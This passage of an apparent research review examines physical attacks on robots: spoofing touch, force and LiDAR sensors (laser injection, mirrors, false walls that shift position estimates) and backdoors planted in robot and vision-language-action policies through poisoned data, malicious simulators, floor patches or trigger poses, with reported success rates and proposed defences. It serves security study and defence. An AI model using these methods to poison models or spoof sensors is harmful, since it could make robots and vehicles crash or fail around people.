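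### Comparing touch with other readings

PhantomTac proposes comparing the touch reading with signals that a magnet near the fingertip would not change, such as the gripper's motor current, the torque in the joints and the speed at which the fingers close. If the sensor reports a firm grip but the motor draws no more current than it does in free air, the contact is probably false. If the sensor reports almost nothing while the current rises and the fingers stop moving, the gripper is probably holding something. The controller could then ignore the touch sensor or stop. The paper does not test this defence, and friction in the gears may hide the small difference in current between a light grip and none. For some tasks, such as identifying a material, there may be no sensor that can replace touch.

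Wang and colleagues suggest defending against radio signals with shielding, radio-frequency filters, and circuits that subtract interference common to two wires. These defenses add cost and complexity, and a stronger signal can overcome some of them. For example, Jiang's group explains that if a shield reduces incoming power ten-thousandfold, an attacker can offset it by transmitting ten thousand times as much power. Ordinary radio shielding also would not stop a magnetic tag, because a constant magnetic field passes through materials such as copper.

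Varying the scan timing unpredictably would make it harder to place false pressure on a particular row, but it would not necessarily prevent a general rise or fall in the readings, which is enough to make a hand drop or crush something. The shape of the false pressure may be a better way to detect an attack. The attacker can control the position of the pressure only along one axis, so software could look for patterns that no real object would produce. Jiang's group notes that most proposed defences against electromagnetic attacks have had little or no experimental testing.

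### Wrists, joints and feet

The simulated lander's leg-contact trigger is more like a foot switch than a grid of touch points. Other robots measure force at the wrist or torque in the joints. Jiang and colleagues' list of attack targets includes touchscreens, the touch sensor on a pair of smart glasses, microphones and thermometers, but no force or torque sensors and no tactile sensors from robot hands. Their review ends in August 2025, before the three studies of robot hands appeared.

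The closest evidence comes from *Transduction Shield* (Tu, Tida and colleagues, 2021). The team first attacked a tyre pump that stops when its pressure sensor reaches a set value. With the pump set to 29.5 pounds per square inch, interference from 30 centimetres away lowered the reading, so the pump inflated the tyre to 36. A signal that raised the reading made it stop at 25. The team found it hard to make the pump stop at an exact pressure they chose.

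The researchers then attacked a load cell, a force sensor with strain gauges whose electrical resistance changes as they stretch. From a metre away, they shifted its amplified output by as much as 10.39 volts. Many wrist and joint sensors also use strain gauges, but this circuit sat on an open test board with loose wires. A compact sensor in a grounded metal case would probably pick up much less interference.

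Their defence is a second circuit that matches the first but does not respond to force. Both pick up the same interference, so the software can subtract it:

corrected reading = sensor output − (dummy output − dummy's normal output)

If the sensor gives 5 volts and the dummy rises from 0 to 3 volts, the corrected reading is 2 volts. In the experiment, this correction reduced the largest error by 89.7%, to 1.07 volts. The circuits have to match closely and sit side by side. If the interference is strong enough to saturate them, the software can raise an alarm but cannot fully recover the true force.

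Some joint sensors may have a similar weak point. A test leg in *Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025) sends its torque readings as analogue voltages to a separate converter, and interference could in principle enter along the way. According to *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a robot arm can combine its joint torques to estimate the forces and torques at its hand. If a policy observes these estimates, a false torque at one joint could change several of them.

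Engineers can also check a joint's torque sensor against a torque calculated from the joint's mechanics. Kukreja (2023), in *Model-Based Sensor Diagnostics for Robotic Manipulators*, studied a joint with a spring between the motor and the arm, where the torque equals the spring's stiffness multiplied by its twist. If the stiffness is 200 newton-metres per radian and the twist is 0.05 radians, the sensor should read 10 newton-metres. Kukreja combined this rule with equations for the joint's motion and the motor's electrical behaviour to detect two kinds of sensor fault in simulation, but did not simulate an attacker.

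Foot switches might be easier to fool because they report only contact or no contact. *An Open Torque-Controlled Modular Robot Architecture for Legged Locomotion Research* (2019) describes a switch in which contact moves a small opening between a lamp and a light sensor, changing an analogue voltage. The switch reacts to a force of 3 newtons within 3 milliseconds. An attacker would only have to push the voltage past the threshold for contact, not hold it at an exact value. On Mars Polar Lander, two false contact readings in a row were enough. But a foot switch has short wires and moves with every step, which could make it harder to attack. No experiment discussed here has tried to spoof a foot switch, or a commercial wrist or joint sensor, on a working robot. Sabouri lists detecting false contact data in legged robots as an open problem.

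An attacker could also change the ground instead of the sensor. In *StepTrigger*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) trained a backdoor into a vision-language model that chooses where a simulated four-legged robot walks. The trigger is the pattern of foot forces produced by a dense patch of small stones or low spikes. This pattern is meant to make the model steer the robot towards a blue cylinder that represents a person. To prevent accidental activation, the training data also paired knocks against walls, sudden stops and other rough contacts with normal behaviour.

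In a test on recorded observations, the model chose the attack in 61 of 80 trigger cases, 6 of 80 cases with other unusual contacts and 1 of 80 ordinary cases. It is unclear where the 80 trigger cases came from, because the dataset had only 124 trigger cases and all of them were used for training. The model also received a map of the room, so it may have learned partly where the patch was as well as how it felt underfoot. In full simulations the robot sometimes turned towards the cylinder, but its route did not always cross the patch, and the paper reports no success rate. A test on a real robot is planned. The foot forces in this attack are real, so comparing them with motor current or joint torque would reveal no contradiction.

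## False points in LiDAR scans

An attacker can spoof a LiDAR from much further away than a fingertip sensor, because a LiDAR accepts light from anywhere in its field of view. After firing each laser pulse, it waits briefly for the reflection. *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit* (2026) notes that the receiver cannot distinguish a real echo from any other light arriving during this wait. The light's arrival time sets the distance of the resulting point, and the laser's direction at that moment sets its angle.

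### How foreign light adds and hides points

In the simplest attack, a device detects a pulse from the LiDAR, waits and sends one back. The false point then appears at

apparent distance = distance to the attacker + (speed of light × added delay) ÷ 2

If an attacker 20 metres away delays its reply by 67 billionths of a second, the false point appears at 30 metres. The attacker can't reply until the LiDAR's pulse reaches it, so this method only produces points further away than the attacker. To place a point closer, the attacker has to answer a pulse that the LiDAR has not fired yet, which is possible with older sensors because they fire in a fixed rhythm. The attacker also chooses the point's direction by choosing which upcoming pulse to answer.

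Attackers use a cruder method to hide an object. They send pulses at a much higher rate than the LiDAR does, so that false light drowns out the real echo. Depending on the sensor, the real points disappear or are replaced by points at random distances. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026) describes the result as nearly random noise, from which software cannot recover the original scene.

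### Sixty points in a recorded street

Ma and colleagues support the idea of LiDAR triggers by citing *Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019). Cao's team attacked a 16-laser LiDAR indoors and placed about 100 false points in a scan, all within a horizontal angle of 8 degrees. About 60 of them appeared reliably. Earlier researchers had placed at most ten false points, in a single row.

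The team then merged these points into scans that Baidu had recorded on roads in Sunnyvale, California, and ran them through Apollo, Baidu's open-source self-driving software. Apollo detected no false obstacles in the first tests, which used the original patterns, 100 different directions and 100 random shapes. A real car nearby can return as many as a thousand points, so 60 points in a narrow beam did not resemble one.

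Cao and colleagues next assumed that the attacker knew Apollo's detection network in full. They searched for the rotation, distance and height of the pattern that would make the network most confident of an obstacle. A standard optimiser often got stuck on poor solutions, so they started it from many different positions. They tested 300 scans from a 30-second drive and counted a success when Apollo detected an obstacle 2 to 8 metres in front of the car. Across patterns of 20, 40 and 60 points, using many starting positions raised the average success rate from 18.9% to 43.3%. With 60 points, the rate reached about 75%.

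A small number of injected points could create a false obstacle because Apollo converted each scan into a grid seen from above, which discarded most of the height information, and then grouped reflections from the road surface with the false points. One false obstacle contained 283 points, 20 of them injected.

| Stage of the attack | How the team tested it |
|---|---|
| Placing false points in a scan | Real laser and real LiDAR, indoors |
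| Detection as an obstacle | Apollo's software, with the points merged into recorded scans |
| Emergency braking | Apollo's simulator, without vehicle physics |
| Aiming at a moving car | Not tested |

In the simulator, the car's speed fell from 43 kilometres per hour to zero within a second, but the simulated car always did exactly what the software planned. The paper is good evidence that an outsider can put points into a scan, but it contains no evidence that an outsider could set a speed, which the half-cheetah's supposed LiDAR trigger would require.

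### Better attacks against better sensors

Attack equipment has since improved a great deal, as *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) summarises. *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2020) used 140 points and no inside knowledge of the detection network. By 2023, a system called PLA-LiDAR could inject 4,200 points, enough to replay the recorded shape of a real vehicle. Two older detection networks reported the false object in 51% to 98% of cases.

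Many newer LiDARs randomly vary the timing of their pulses, or give each pulse a recognisable pattern, called a fingerprint, and ignore light without it. Manufacturers introduced these features to stop LiDARs from interfering with one another, but the features also hinder attackers. Random timing prevents an attacker from predicting when the next pulse will leave, so false returns prepared in advance produce scattered points instead of the shape of a car.

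Neither feature restores an echo that other light has drowned out. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on LiDAR, describes a removal attack on new-generation sensors that needs no synchronisation with them. The 2026 chip paper reports that adaptive removal attacks still work on sensors with timing fingerprints. Its design chooses new random parameters for every shot to try to use only echoes of the LiDAR's own laser.

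Aiming at a moving target is also easier than it was in 2019. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, built a system that tracks a vehicle's LiDAR and keeps a laser pointed at it. For safety, they ran their removal tests on a vehicle with self-driving software at 5 kilometres per hour, at night, on a private road. Removal does not work in every scan, because the attacker's receiver sometimes misses the LiDAR's pulse.

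An attacker can now add detailed false shapes to the scans of older LiDAR sensors, but on many newer ones can do little more than erase points. This makes LiDAR spoofing awkward to use as a trigger.

### A mirror in place of a laser

Random timing and fingerprints have another weakness, which is that they would probably accept any light that came from the LiDAR itself. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used ordinary mirrors to redirect the sensor's own pulses.

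A pulse that hits a mirror may bounce to another surface and return by the same route. The LiDAR assumes that the light travelled in a straight line, so it reports

measured distance = LiDAR to mirror + mirror to object

and places the point behind the mirror. If the mirror is 5 metres away and reflects a wall 4 metres from it, the LiDAR reports a surface 9 metres away, where there may be nothing. A mirror can also hide an object behind it by sending the pulses elsewhere. When the team put one in front of a traffic cone 4 metres from the car, the cone disappeared from the scan at every angle they tested, and the car's map showed free space.

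They ran the tests on a car with Autoware, another open-source driving system. A phantom from two mirror tiles appeared as an unknown object. Four tiles led the software to classify it as a car with 65% confidence, and six raised the confidence to 74%. Driving autonomously at 8 kilometres per hour, the car stopped for the phantom. The mirror's angle determined whether it stopped well before the turn or braked hard with the phantom only a few metres away.

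The collision in the study happened only in a simulator, where the car braked from just over 25 kilometres per hour and the vehicle behind ran into it. The team also did not test the hidden cone with the car driving itself, so the evidence for unnecessary stops is much stronger than the evidence for crashes.

Mirrors give an attacker little control after installation, because the phantom depends on the car's position and on what the mirror reflects. A thermal camera might expose the attack. In the team's images, the mirror was cooler than the road, and the spot where the phantom vehicle appeared in the LiDAR scan was no warmer than the ground around it. On a hot day, such temperature differences can disappear.

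### Which phantoms the software accepts

Cao's team needed an optimised pattern to deceive one network from 2019. Zhang, Panse and colleagues tested nine newer networks on driving data from Waymo, the self-driving company. Their results only partly supported the expectation that newer networks, particularly those that combine several scans, would be harder to fool.

Everything in the benchmark is simulated. To inject a phantom vehicle, the team copied the points of a real vehicle from another scene and pasted them 15 to 20 metres ahead of the car, leaving out any points that a real object would block from view. To remove a real vehicle, they deleted 90% to 100% of the points in a sector around it, using rates that Sato's group had measured. Each attack lasted 3.2 seconds and was followed by 3.2 seconds of clean data. An injection succeeded if the network drew a box that closely matched the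 phantom, and a removal succeeded if no box closely matched the real vehicle.

The table shows four of the nine networks. The phantoms here have 500 to 1,000 points and stay at a fixed place on the road, and the removal sector is 60 degrees wide.

| Network | Scans combined | Accuracy on clean data (out of 100) | Phantom accepted | Real vehicle missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
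| LoGoNet, with cameras | 1 | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

The networks that were most accurate on clean data were more robust to missing points but detected more phantom objects. But when the simulation deleted every point in a 20-degree sector, all nine networks missed the vehicle at least 94% of the time. Using cameras as well did not protect LoGoNet from phantoms, even though the attack changed only the LiDAR data.

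Combining scans gave limited protection because the networks relied mostly on the newest one. In one removal test, PTT missed the vehicle about 85% of the time during the attack but only about 10% of the time in the first clean scan, even though 31 of the 32 scans it was using were still corrupted. An attack therefore takes effect quickly, but the attacker has to keep it going to maintain the effect.

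The team suspects that a common training method makes networks vulnerable to phantoms. Developers often give a network more examples by pasting objects from one scan into another, which is much the same as injecting phantoms. One network missed fewer real vehicles when the team gave it a memory of where objects had been, but it accepted more phantoms in five of six settings. The team takes this as a sign that the fault lies in the training data, not in how networks combine scans. Training the same network without pasted objects would test this more directly. The benchmark also creates its phantoms by pasting in recorded vehicles, so it may exaggerate the effect of a real laser, which produces less tidy points.

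### From false points to the brakes

A car that detects a phantom object does not necessarily brake. *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reviews 121 papers on attacks and defences and traces how each error would pass through a complete driving system. One of its examples is a false vehicle that a laser creates in front of a self-driving car.

After the LiDAR network detects the phantom, the system compares it with the camera images, which show an empty road. The attack continues only if the software gives the LiDAR data more weight. The review covered 59 attacks on object detection or localisation, but researchers had tested only four of them against a system that combined several sensors.

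Tracking software then links detections from successive scans, so a phantom that appears in only one scan will probably not last. Tracking can also help the attacker, because it fills short gaps in a phantom's detections. An attacker trying to hide a real vehicle has to keep it hidden for longer, because the software keeps tracking the vehicle for a while after detections stop.

Finally, the planner brakes hard only for something close and in the car's path. Zhang, Luo and colleagues expect many laser attacks to fail at this step, because a real object less than 5 metres away returns a dense cloud of points, which is difficult to imitate against modern sensors and detection networks.

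According to the review, an attack is more feasible if the phantom stays further away but moves. Suppose it appears 20 metres ahead in the next lane and drifts sideways by 0.2 metres per scan, at ten scans a second. The prediction software calculates a sideways speed of 2 metres per second and expects the phantom to cross a 3.5-metre lane in under two seconds. The planner may then brake because of the predicted collision alone. The attack requires a convincing phantom in many scans in a row, and the review does not test it with a real laser. The result also depends on the software. Apollo, for example, smooths an object's path before predicting where it will go, and may make no prediction at all for a slow one.

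The Autoware car stopped because a mirror created false points in its LiDAR scan. Two of the obstacles to such an attack were absent. The car's main object detector used LiDAR, so camera data had little opportunity to correct a false detection, and a mirror can produce a dense cluster of false points at close range.

### Shifting a robot's own position

Many robots also use LiDAR to work out where they are. In scan matching, software lays each new scan over the previous one, or over a map, and treats the shift that gives the best fit as the robot's own movement. As Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DisorientLiDAR*, write it, the software looks for the rotation R and shift t that minimise

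Σ wᵢ × ‖R pᵢ + t − qᵢ‖²

where pᵢ is a point in the new scan, qᵢ its partner in the old one and wᵢ the confidence that they belong together. If the robot does not turn and all weights are equal, the best t is simply the average of qᵢ − pᵢ.

Suppose a robot stands still, with 300 matched points on real walls and 100 on a false wall ahead. Between scans, the real points stay in place, but the false wall moves 1 metre further away, as if the robot had backed up by a metre. The average shift across all 400 points is 0.25 metres, so the software calculates that the robot has moved backwards by that distance.

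*SLAMSpoof* (2025) reports the first real-world attack of this kind on a LiDAR-equipped robot travelling a long distance. It looked for places where scan matching was already fragile, and such attacks worked mainly where there were few walls or other features. In *D-SLAMSpoof*, Nagata, Koide and colleagues (2026) made the attack work in cities and indoors. They replaced the curved false wall of earlier attacks, whose points pull the position estimate in many directions and partly cancel out, with a flat wall or a corner, whose points pull it in one direction. They also made the wall move between scans.

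The wall must not move too far between scans, because the software discards any pair of points farther apart than a set limit. The error was largest when the wall moved at 9.8 metres per second (about a metre per scan) with a limit of 1 metre, and at 4.9 metres per second with a limit of half a metre.

The team simulated the attack from 100 roadside positions on each of three routes, against three widely used positioning programs. They counted a trial as a success if the estimated position was wrong by at least 3 metres. This is a demanding threshold, because earlier work cited in the paper says an error of 0.29 metres can be enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. The moving wall succeeded in 87.2% of trials on average, and a stationary curved wall in 22.8%.

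Nagata and colleagues then fired a real laser at a LiDAR and IMU on a mobile rig indoors. The attack succeeded close to 100% of the time against all three programs, including the two that also use the IMU. However, the 100 trials were repeated runs of the software on the recorded data, not 100 separate laser attacks, and nothing used the false position to steer. The LiDAR was the same older model that Cao's group had used. Nagata's group expects sensors with random timing to resist the attack.

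Lao's group used material that absorbs infrared light instead of a laser. They identified the parts of a street that three learned matching networks relied on most and covered objects there with the material. The matching became less accurate because the most useful points were missing. The attacker needs a copy of the network and the car's route to choose those places.

As a defence, Nagata and colleagues propose checking the LiDAR's account of the robot's movement against the IMU and wheel sensors, which false points do not affect. The software combines the disagreement in direction and in speed into one score:

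D = w₁ × direction error + w₂ × speed error

If D exceeds a threshold, the robot ignores the LiDAR position and estimates its movement from the inertial sensors alone. When the attack ends, it restarts scan matching and joins the new path to the old one. In the example above, the LiDAR would show the robot moving backwards while its wheels were still.

In simulation, the check caught 97% of the errors, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The robot's position drifted much less with the check than without it. The team tuned the weights and the threshold on other routes, and says that choosing them for an unknown route is still difficult. The protection is temporary because inertial errors grow with time, and it depends on nobody disturbing the IMU as well.

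### What kind of trigger could LiDAR carry?

A distance would be the easiest trigger to deliver by laser. Some policies receive a list of LiDAR distances, one for each direction, and on an older sensor an attacker could add a point at a chosen distance in a chosen direction. The main difficulty is the robot's movement. According to the formula for the apparent distance, if the robot moves 15 centimetres towards the attacker, the false point also moves 15 centimetres closer unless the attacker corrects the delay. A backdoor that responds to a range of distances would tolerate this change.

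An attacker targeting a newer sensor might have to use missing data as the trigger, such as a block of directions with no echo. Open ground and dark surfaces can produce the same pattern, so the backdoor would probably activate by accident.

Speed is much harder to spoof because software has to calculate it. If a phantom object appears at 20 metres in one scan and at 19.5 metres in the next, a tenth of a second later, it seems to approach at 5 metres per second. This changes only the speed calculated for an object. To change the robot's estimate of its own speed, the attacker has to distort the scan matching.

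Suppose the trigger is a forward speed of −5 metres per second, the robot is actually driving forwards at 1, and the LiDAR makes ten scans a second. The real points then show a movement of 0.1 metres per scan, and the attacker needs the average to be −0.5. If the software discards pairs more than a metre apart, a retreating false wall can contribute at most about −1 metre per scan. With a share f of the matched points on the false wall, the calculation is

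0.1 × (1 − f) − 1 × f = −0.5

which gives f = 0.55. More than half of the matched points would have to be false. If only a quarter were, the calculated speed would be −1.75 metres per second. The share also changes whenever a real wall comes into view or disappears, so the result would be unlikely to stay at one value. The false wall itself can retreat for only a few seconds before it passes the end of the LiDAR's range.

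One study of backdoors on a physical robot assumes the attacker cannot interfere with LiDAR. Ordinary spoofing needs precise aim, exact timing and continuous contact with the sensor, which is hard to maintain when the robot is moving. An attacker with earlier access to the sensor can instead use malware. *Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (2026) describes malware inside the LiDAR that alters the points after an outsider switches it on with a modulated signal.

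Researchers who put backdoors into LiDAR object detectors have mostly used triggers made of points that an object in the scene could produce, rather than points injected with a laser, so the sensor can work normally. Parsons and Li (2026), in *Mirage*, credit Zhang and colleagues with the first such attack. Zhang's group added an object-shaped trigger to a small share of the training scans and changed the labels to match. The backdoor also worked with physical objects.

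Such triggers can be unreliable because a small object returns few points, and their number varies with distance and angle. *MOBA* (2025) therefore bases the trigger on the object's material and models how strongly that material reflects laser light.

Parsons and Li left the training labels correct, which avoids the risk that a person or program will check them and notice a change. They added a pattern of 250 points to cars in the training data, so that the network learned to treat the pattern as a sign of a car. When the same pattern appeared on a pedestrian or cyclist, the network often detected a car. With 0.5% of the training data altered, this happened in 73% of cases on PointPillars, a common detector, which otherwise worked almost as well as one trained on unaltered data. They designed the pattern on a different detector, so the attacker did not need to know which one the victim would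 train.

A robot would probably still avoid a person it had labelled as a car, but it could mispredict their movements. In some cases, the network did not detect the person at all.

Parsons and Li added all the points in software and leave open whether the attack works with a physical object. Their search for the pattern starts from a ball filled with random points, and they place the finished pattern at the centre of the person. A real LiDAR detects only the surfaces that face it, so an object might not reproduce the points in the middle of the pattern.

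## Backdoors tested on physical robots

Three studies from 2026 tested backdoored policies on real robots, but none of them spoofed a sensor. Daze, the attack in *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026), hides a backdoor in a training simulator. The attack in *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* uses a printed patch on the floor as its trigger. The trigger in *State Backdoor* (Guo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the robot arm's starting pose.

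| Attack | Robot | How the attacker plants the backdoor | Trigger | What the sensors report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daze | TurtleBot 2 (wheeled) and Fetch (wheeled, with an arm) | Supplies a malicious simulator | Piece of foam hanging in front of the robot | True distances to the foam |
| Diffusion-guided attack | TurtleBot 3 (wheeled) | Retrains the policy with patches pasted into its camera images | Printed patch on the floor | True image of the patch, true LiDAR distances |
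| State Backdoor | SO-101 arm with six joints | Alters recordings used for training | Slightly unusual starting pose | True joint angles |

### A backdoor hidden in the simulator

The reward-based attacks on simulated robots require access to the rewards, which an attacker who only supplies the simulator often lacks. Common robot simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet receive an action and return the robot's next state, and the customer's software calculates the reward. Daze therefore changes only what the policy observes and which actions the simulator carries out.

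It relies on the fact that acting at random is a bad way to do almost any task. About once in every 100 steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the observation. The next step depends on the policy's action:

- If the action is close enough to the target action, the simulator discards it. Nothing moves, the trigger disappears, and the policy chooses again from the true observation.
- Otherwise, the simulator carries out random actions for several steps, whatever the policy does. It marks the observations during this time, for example with noise, so that the policy can tell them from ordinary ones.

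The number of random steps is eight times the distance between the chosen action and the target, rounded up. On the TurtleBot, an action is a pair of wheel speeds between −1 and 1, and the distance is the larger of the two wheel-speed differences. If the target is (1, 1) and the policy chooses (0.2, 0.9), the distance is 0.8 and the robot moves at random for seven steps. If the policy chooses (0.6, 0.9), the robot moves at random for four. The penalty shrinks as the chosen action gets closer to the target, which helps the policy find the target action by trial and error.

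Suppose the policy would earn 200 more points on average, and seven random steps would reduce this to 190. The policy then loses 10 points by ignoring the trigger and almost none by taking the target action. If all rewards in the task were a hundred times smaller, the loss would shrink in proportion, and the target action would still be the better choice. The attacker therefore does not have to find a backdoor reward that suits the task, which was the main difficulty for earlier attacks.

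The simulator discards the target action during training, so the policy can learn to accelerate whenever the trigger appears without crashing as a result, but the real robot carries out the command.

Rathbun and colleagues proved that, for tasks in which acting at random is never part of the best strategy, any policy that is optimal in the malicious simulator always gives the target action when the trigger appears. They also proved that such a policy is optimal for the original task when there is no trigger, because always giving the target action avoids the random steps. Like the SleeperNets proof, this one assumes that the trigger never occurs naturally and applies only to optimal policies. It is also for a slightly different version of the attack, in which the random phase ends by chance instead of after a set number of steps.

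In simulation, Daze reached success rates of 92.4% on the half-cheetah, 94.1% on the hopper and 98.5% on a reaching arm. Versions of TrojDRL and SleeperNets that the team adapted for continuous commands reached at most 65.5% and 7.5% respectively, even though both could alter the rewards. On the hopper, shortening Daze's random phase by using a multiplier of one instead of eight lowered the success rate from 92% to 40%. An action counted as a match if it was within 0.2 of the target, four times the tolerance in most of Ma and colleagues' tests. The trigger in these three tasks was an extra number that was added to the end of the observation and did not correspond to any sensor.

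### Foam in front of a depth camera

In the real trials, the policies received images from a depth camera, which measures the distance to whatever each pixel shows. In the TurtleBot task, called Intersection, the robot must wait for a second robot to clear a junction before crossing it. It earns 200 points for reaching the other side, loses points for entering too early or coming within 0.6 metres of the other robot, and loses 100 for a collision. The policy receives eight successive depth images and sets the speed of each wheel.

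The trigger was a small plus sign cut out of foam, which the team hung from the ceiling in the robot's view. During training, they slightly varied the position, size and depth values of the simulated plus sign so that the policy would also respond to the real one. The target action was to move forward at full speed.

In the team's videos, the robot waits and crosses safely without the foam trigger. In one run with the foam in view, it begins to stop, then drives on and hits the other robot. Speeds recorded in two runs show the same change, with the robot accelerating and almost never turning once the foam is present. In the second task, a Fetch robot carries a ball on a plate to a table 3 metres away. With the foam present, it turns sharply left, hits a wall and drops the ball.

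The trials show that a backdoor can still work after the move from a simulator to a real robot, but not how reliably. The paper lists success rates of 92.3% for Intersection and 93.2% for the Fetch task under the heading "Real World Environments", but both come from simulation. The team also made the transfer easier by making the real test areas closely match the simulated ones and putting flat walls around the real areas, which kept other objects out of the images.

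Rathbun and colleagues believe theirs is the first backdoor trained by reinforcement learning to cause harmful behaviour in a real robot. The claim is limited to backdoors trained this way. TrojanRobot, an earlier attack included in Li and colleagues' survey of embodied AI, worked in the physical world through a malicious module for interpreting camera images.

The depth camera measured the foam correctly, so nobody had to falsify a reading. However, the team also noticed that bright objects sometimes made their depth camera report zeros for part of the image, which suggests how a false reading might serve as a trigger. A bright light might activate a backdoor that responded to a block of zeros, although ordinary glare could also activate it by accident. The team did not test this. They mention the fault as one of the disturbances that developers add to simulated images to make policies more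 robust, and among which an attacker could hide a trigger. As a precaution, they recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code the customer can inspect.

### A floor patch that leaves the LiDAR alone

The diffusion-guided attack also targets a TurtleBot, but one that combines a colour camera with a LiDAR. At each step, the policy receives an image x and a list s of 36 LiDAR distances. According to *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability*, an attacker can put something in front of the camera, but LiDAR and odometry (the robot's record of its own movement) "remain uncontrollable". The observation with the trigger is therefore

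(τ(x), s)

where τ replaces a small square of the image with the patch and s keeps its true value. A flat patch on the floor should not show up in the LiDAR readings, since this kind of LiDAR scans a horizontal plane above the ground.

Ma and colleagues assumed nearly the opposite in their simulations, where the attacker could set a force, IMU or LiDAR reading to any value. Neither study tested its assumption, and the LiDAR spoofing experiments do not fully support either one. When testing a backdoor, it is more cautious to assume that the attacker cannot spoof the LiDAR, because an attack that succeeds without LiDAR spoofing works whether or not such spoofing is possible.

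The team first trained an ordinary policy in simulation to reach a goal without hitting obstacles, then retrained it in batches of 2,048 steps. In each batch, they selected the 5% of steps (about 100) whose results differed most from the learning algorithm's predictions, since these steps influence the policy most. They pasted a patch into the camera image at each of these steps and trained the policy to respond with a target command (turn left, turn right, drive straight ahead or stop).

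The team generated the patches with a diffusion model, a network that gradually turns random noise into an image. They trained the model alongside the policy to produce many different patches that all led to the target command. They also varied the patches' size, brightness and contrast and covered parts of some, to imitate what a real camera might see. For the real-world trials, they printed a patch and placed it on the robot's route.

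The paper describes an attacker who can alter only a small part of the training data. But in the paper's algorithm, the attacker also trains the policy directly to output the target command, which requires control over training. The method therefore better fits an attacker who downloads a policy, retrains it and republishes it.

The figures below come from the real robot. They include BadRL, an older attack that also alters only the most influential steps.

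| Attack | Reached the goal, no patch | Target behaviour, patch present |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.1% | – |
| SleeperNets | 88.7% | 21.3% |
| TrojDRL | 85.6% | 34.5% |
| BadRL | 87.3% | 57.0% |
| Diffusion-guided attack | 89.1% | 83.5% |

With a second learning algorithm, the diffusion-guided attack succeeded in 76.3% of trials, compared with 46.5% for the best older method. The results section doesn't include the number of trials, so the precision of these rates is hard to judge. Patching 15% of the steps instead of 5% raised the attack's success rate to 89.4%, but the robot then reached its goal in only 81.6% of trials without the patch.

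The paper attributes the older methods' low scores mainly to the LiDAR. A fixed patch appears with different LiDAR distances on every drive, so a policy trained with only that patch may not respond to it reliably. Varied patches are supposed to teach the policy a more general response. Replacing the generated patches with a single one did lower the success rate to 43.4%. But a fixed patch could also fail because a real camera sees it from a new angle or in a different light. Leaving out the artificial changes in size and brightness lowered the rate to 56.7%, so such differences clearly mattered. Repeating the test with a camera-only policy could separate the two explanations. The paper also offers an inequality to support its explanation, but does not prove it.

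### A starting pose as the trigger

A vision-language-action model receives camera images and an instruction such as "Open the drawer", and often the robot's joint angles. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) classifies State Backdoor as an attack on this record of the robot's position.

Developers usually train a ready-made model further on recordings of their own robot. Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker can alter these recordings but knows nothing about the model. The attacker changes the arm's starting pose in 10% of the recordings from s₀, its six normal joint angles, to the trigger pose, s₀ + t. The attacker also reverses the movements in these recordings by replacing each action a with −a, so the model learns to fail whenever the arm starts in the trigger pose.

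Random movements were less effective. In tests with one model, SmolVLA, they reduced the attack's success rate from around 90% to between 68% and 76% and made the model worse at its ordinary tasks. Guo and colleagues suggest that the model treats random movements as outliers, while reversed movements form a pattern it can learn.

If the shift t is large, the pose looks odd to anyone watching, but if it is too small, the model may not learn to recognise it. The attacker looks for the t that minimises

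O(t) = λ₁ × f₁(t) + λ₂ × f₂(t) + λ₃ × f₃(t)

using a substitute for the victim's model. The three parts are:

- f₁, the difference between the model's movements from the trigger pose and the intended failed movements. A low value means that the backdoor works.
- f₂, the difference between its movements from the normal pose and the correct ones. A low value means that the model still does its job.
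- f₃ = ‖t‖², the sum of the squared shifts in the six joint angles. A low value means that the pose looks normal.

The team gave all three parts the same weight. During the search, they replaced f₃ with a penalty of (f₃ − δ)², which applies only when f₃ exceeds a limit δ. If the limit were 50, for example, turning two joints by 5 degrees each would give f₃ = 50 and no penalty. Turning them by 6 degrees each would give f₃ = 72 and a penalty of 484, so the search quickly rejects larger shifts.

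The search uses a genetic algorithm. It starts with 50 random shifts, keeps the best ones, blends them, adds small random changes and repeats this for 300 rounds. The search took between 1.7 and 2.6 hours per task.

Someone has to put the arm into the trigger pose to activate the backdoor. Guo and colleagues assume that the attacker is a maintenance technician, who would normally reset the joints during calibration. The technician physically moves the arm, so the joint sensors report its true angles. The trigger consists of sensor readings, but the attack is not evidence that anyone could falsify them. A technician could sabotage the arm in simpler ways, but a slightly unusual starting pose might attract less attention.

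An outsider who falsified a joint angle might not activate the backdoor. If a motor is holding a joint at its normal starting angle and the attacker makes the joint's sensor read 5 degrees too high, the motor turns the joint back by 5 degrees and the reading returns to normal. The arm is then in the wrong pose, but the model receives the usual starting angles instead of the trigger.

### How often the arm failed

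Guo and colleagues tested five models on the SO-101, a low-cost, partly 3D-printable arm. ACT and Diffusion Policy are small networks, while SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA build on larger pretrained models. The five tasks were putting a block in a bin, opening a drawer, pressing a button, inserting a peg into a hole and pushing a tennis ball between two others. Each task had 100 training recordings. The table gives the range over the five tasks.

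| Model | Task success, unpoisoned | Task success, backdoored, normal pose | Task failure, backdoored, trigger pose |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 80.4–84.6% | 78.6–83.7% | 92.1–98.3% |
| Diffusion Policy | 85.2–90.4% | 85.1–89.2% | 90.4–94.0% |
| SmolVLA | 89.1–93.2% | 86.6–91.0% | 89.5–92.3% |
| π0 | 96.0–100% | 94.3–97.1% | 94.3–96.1% |
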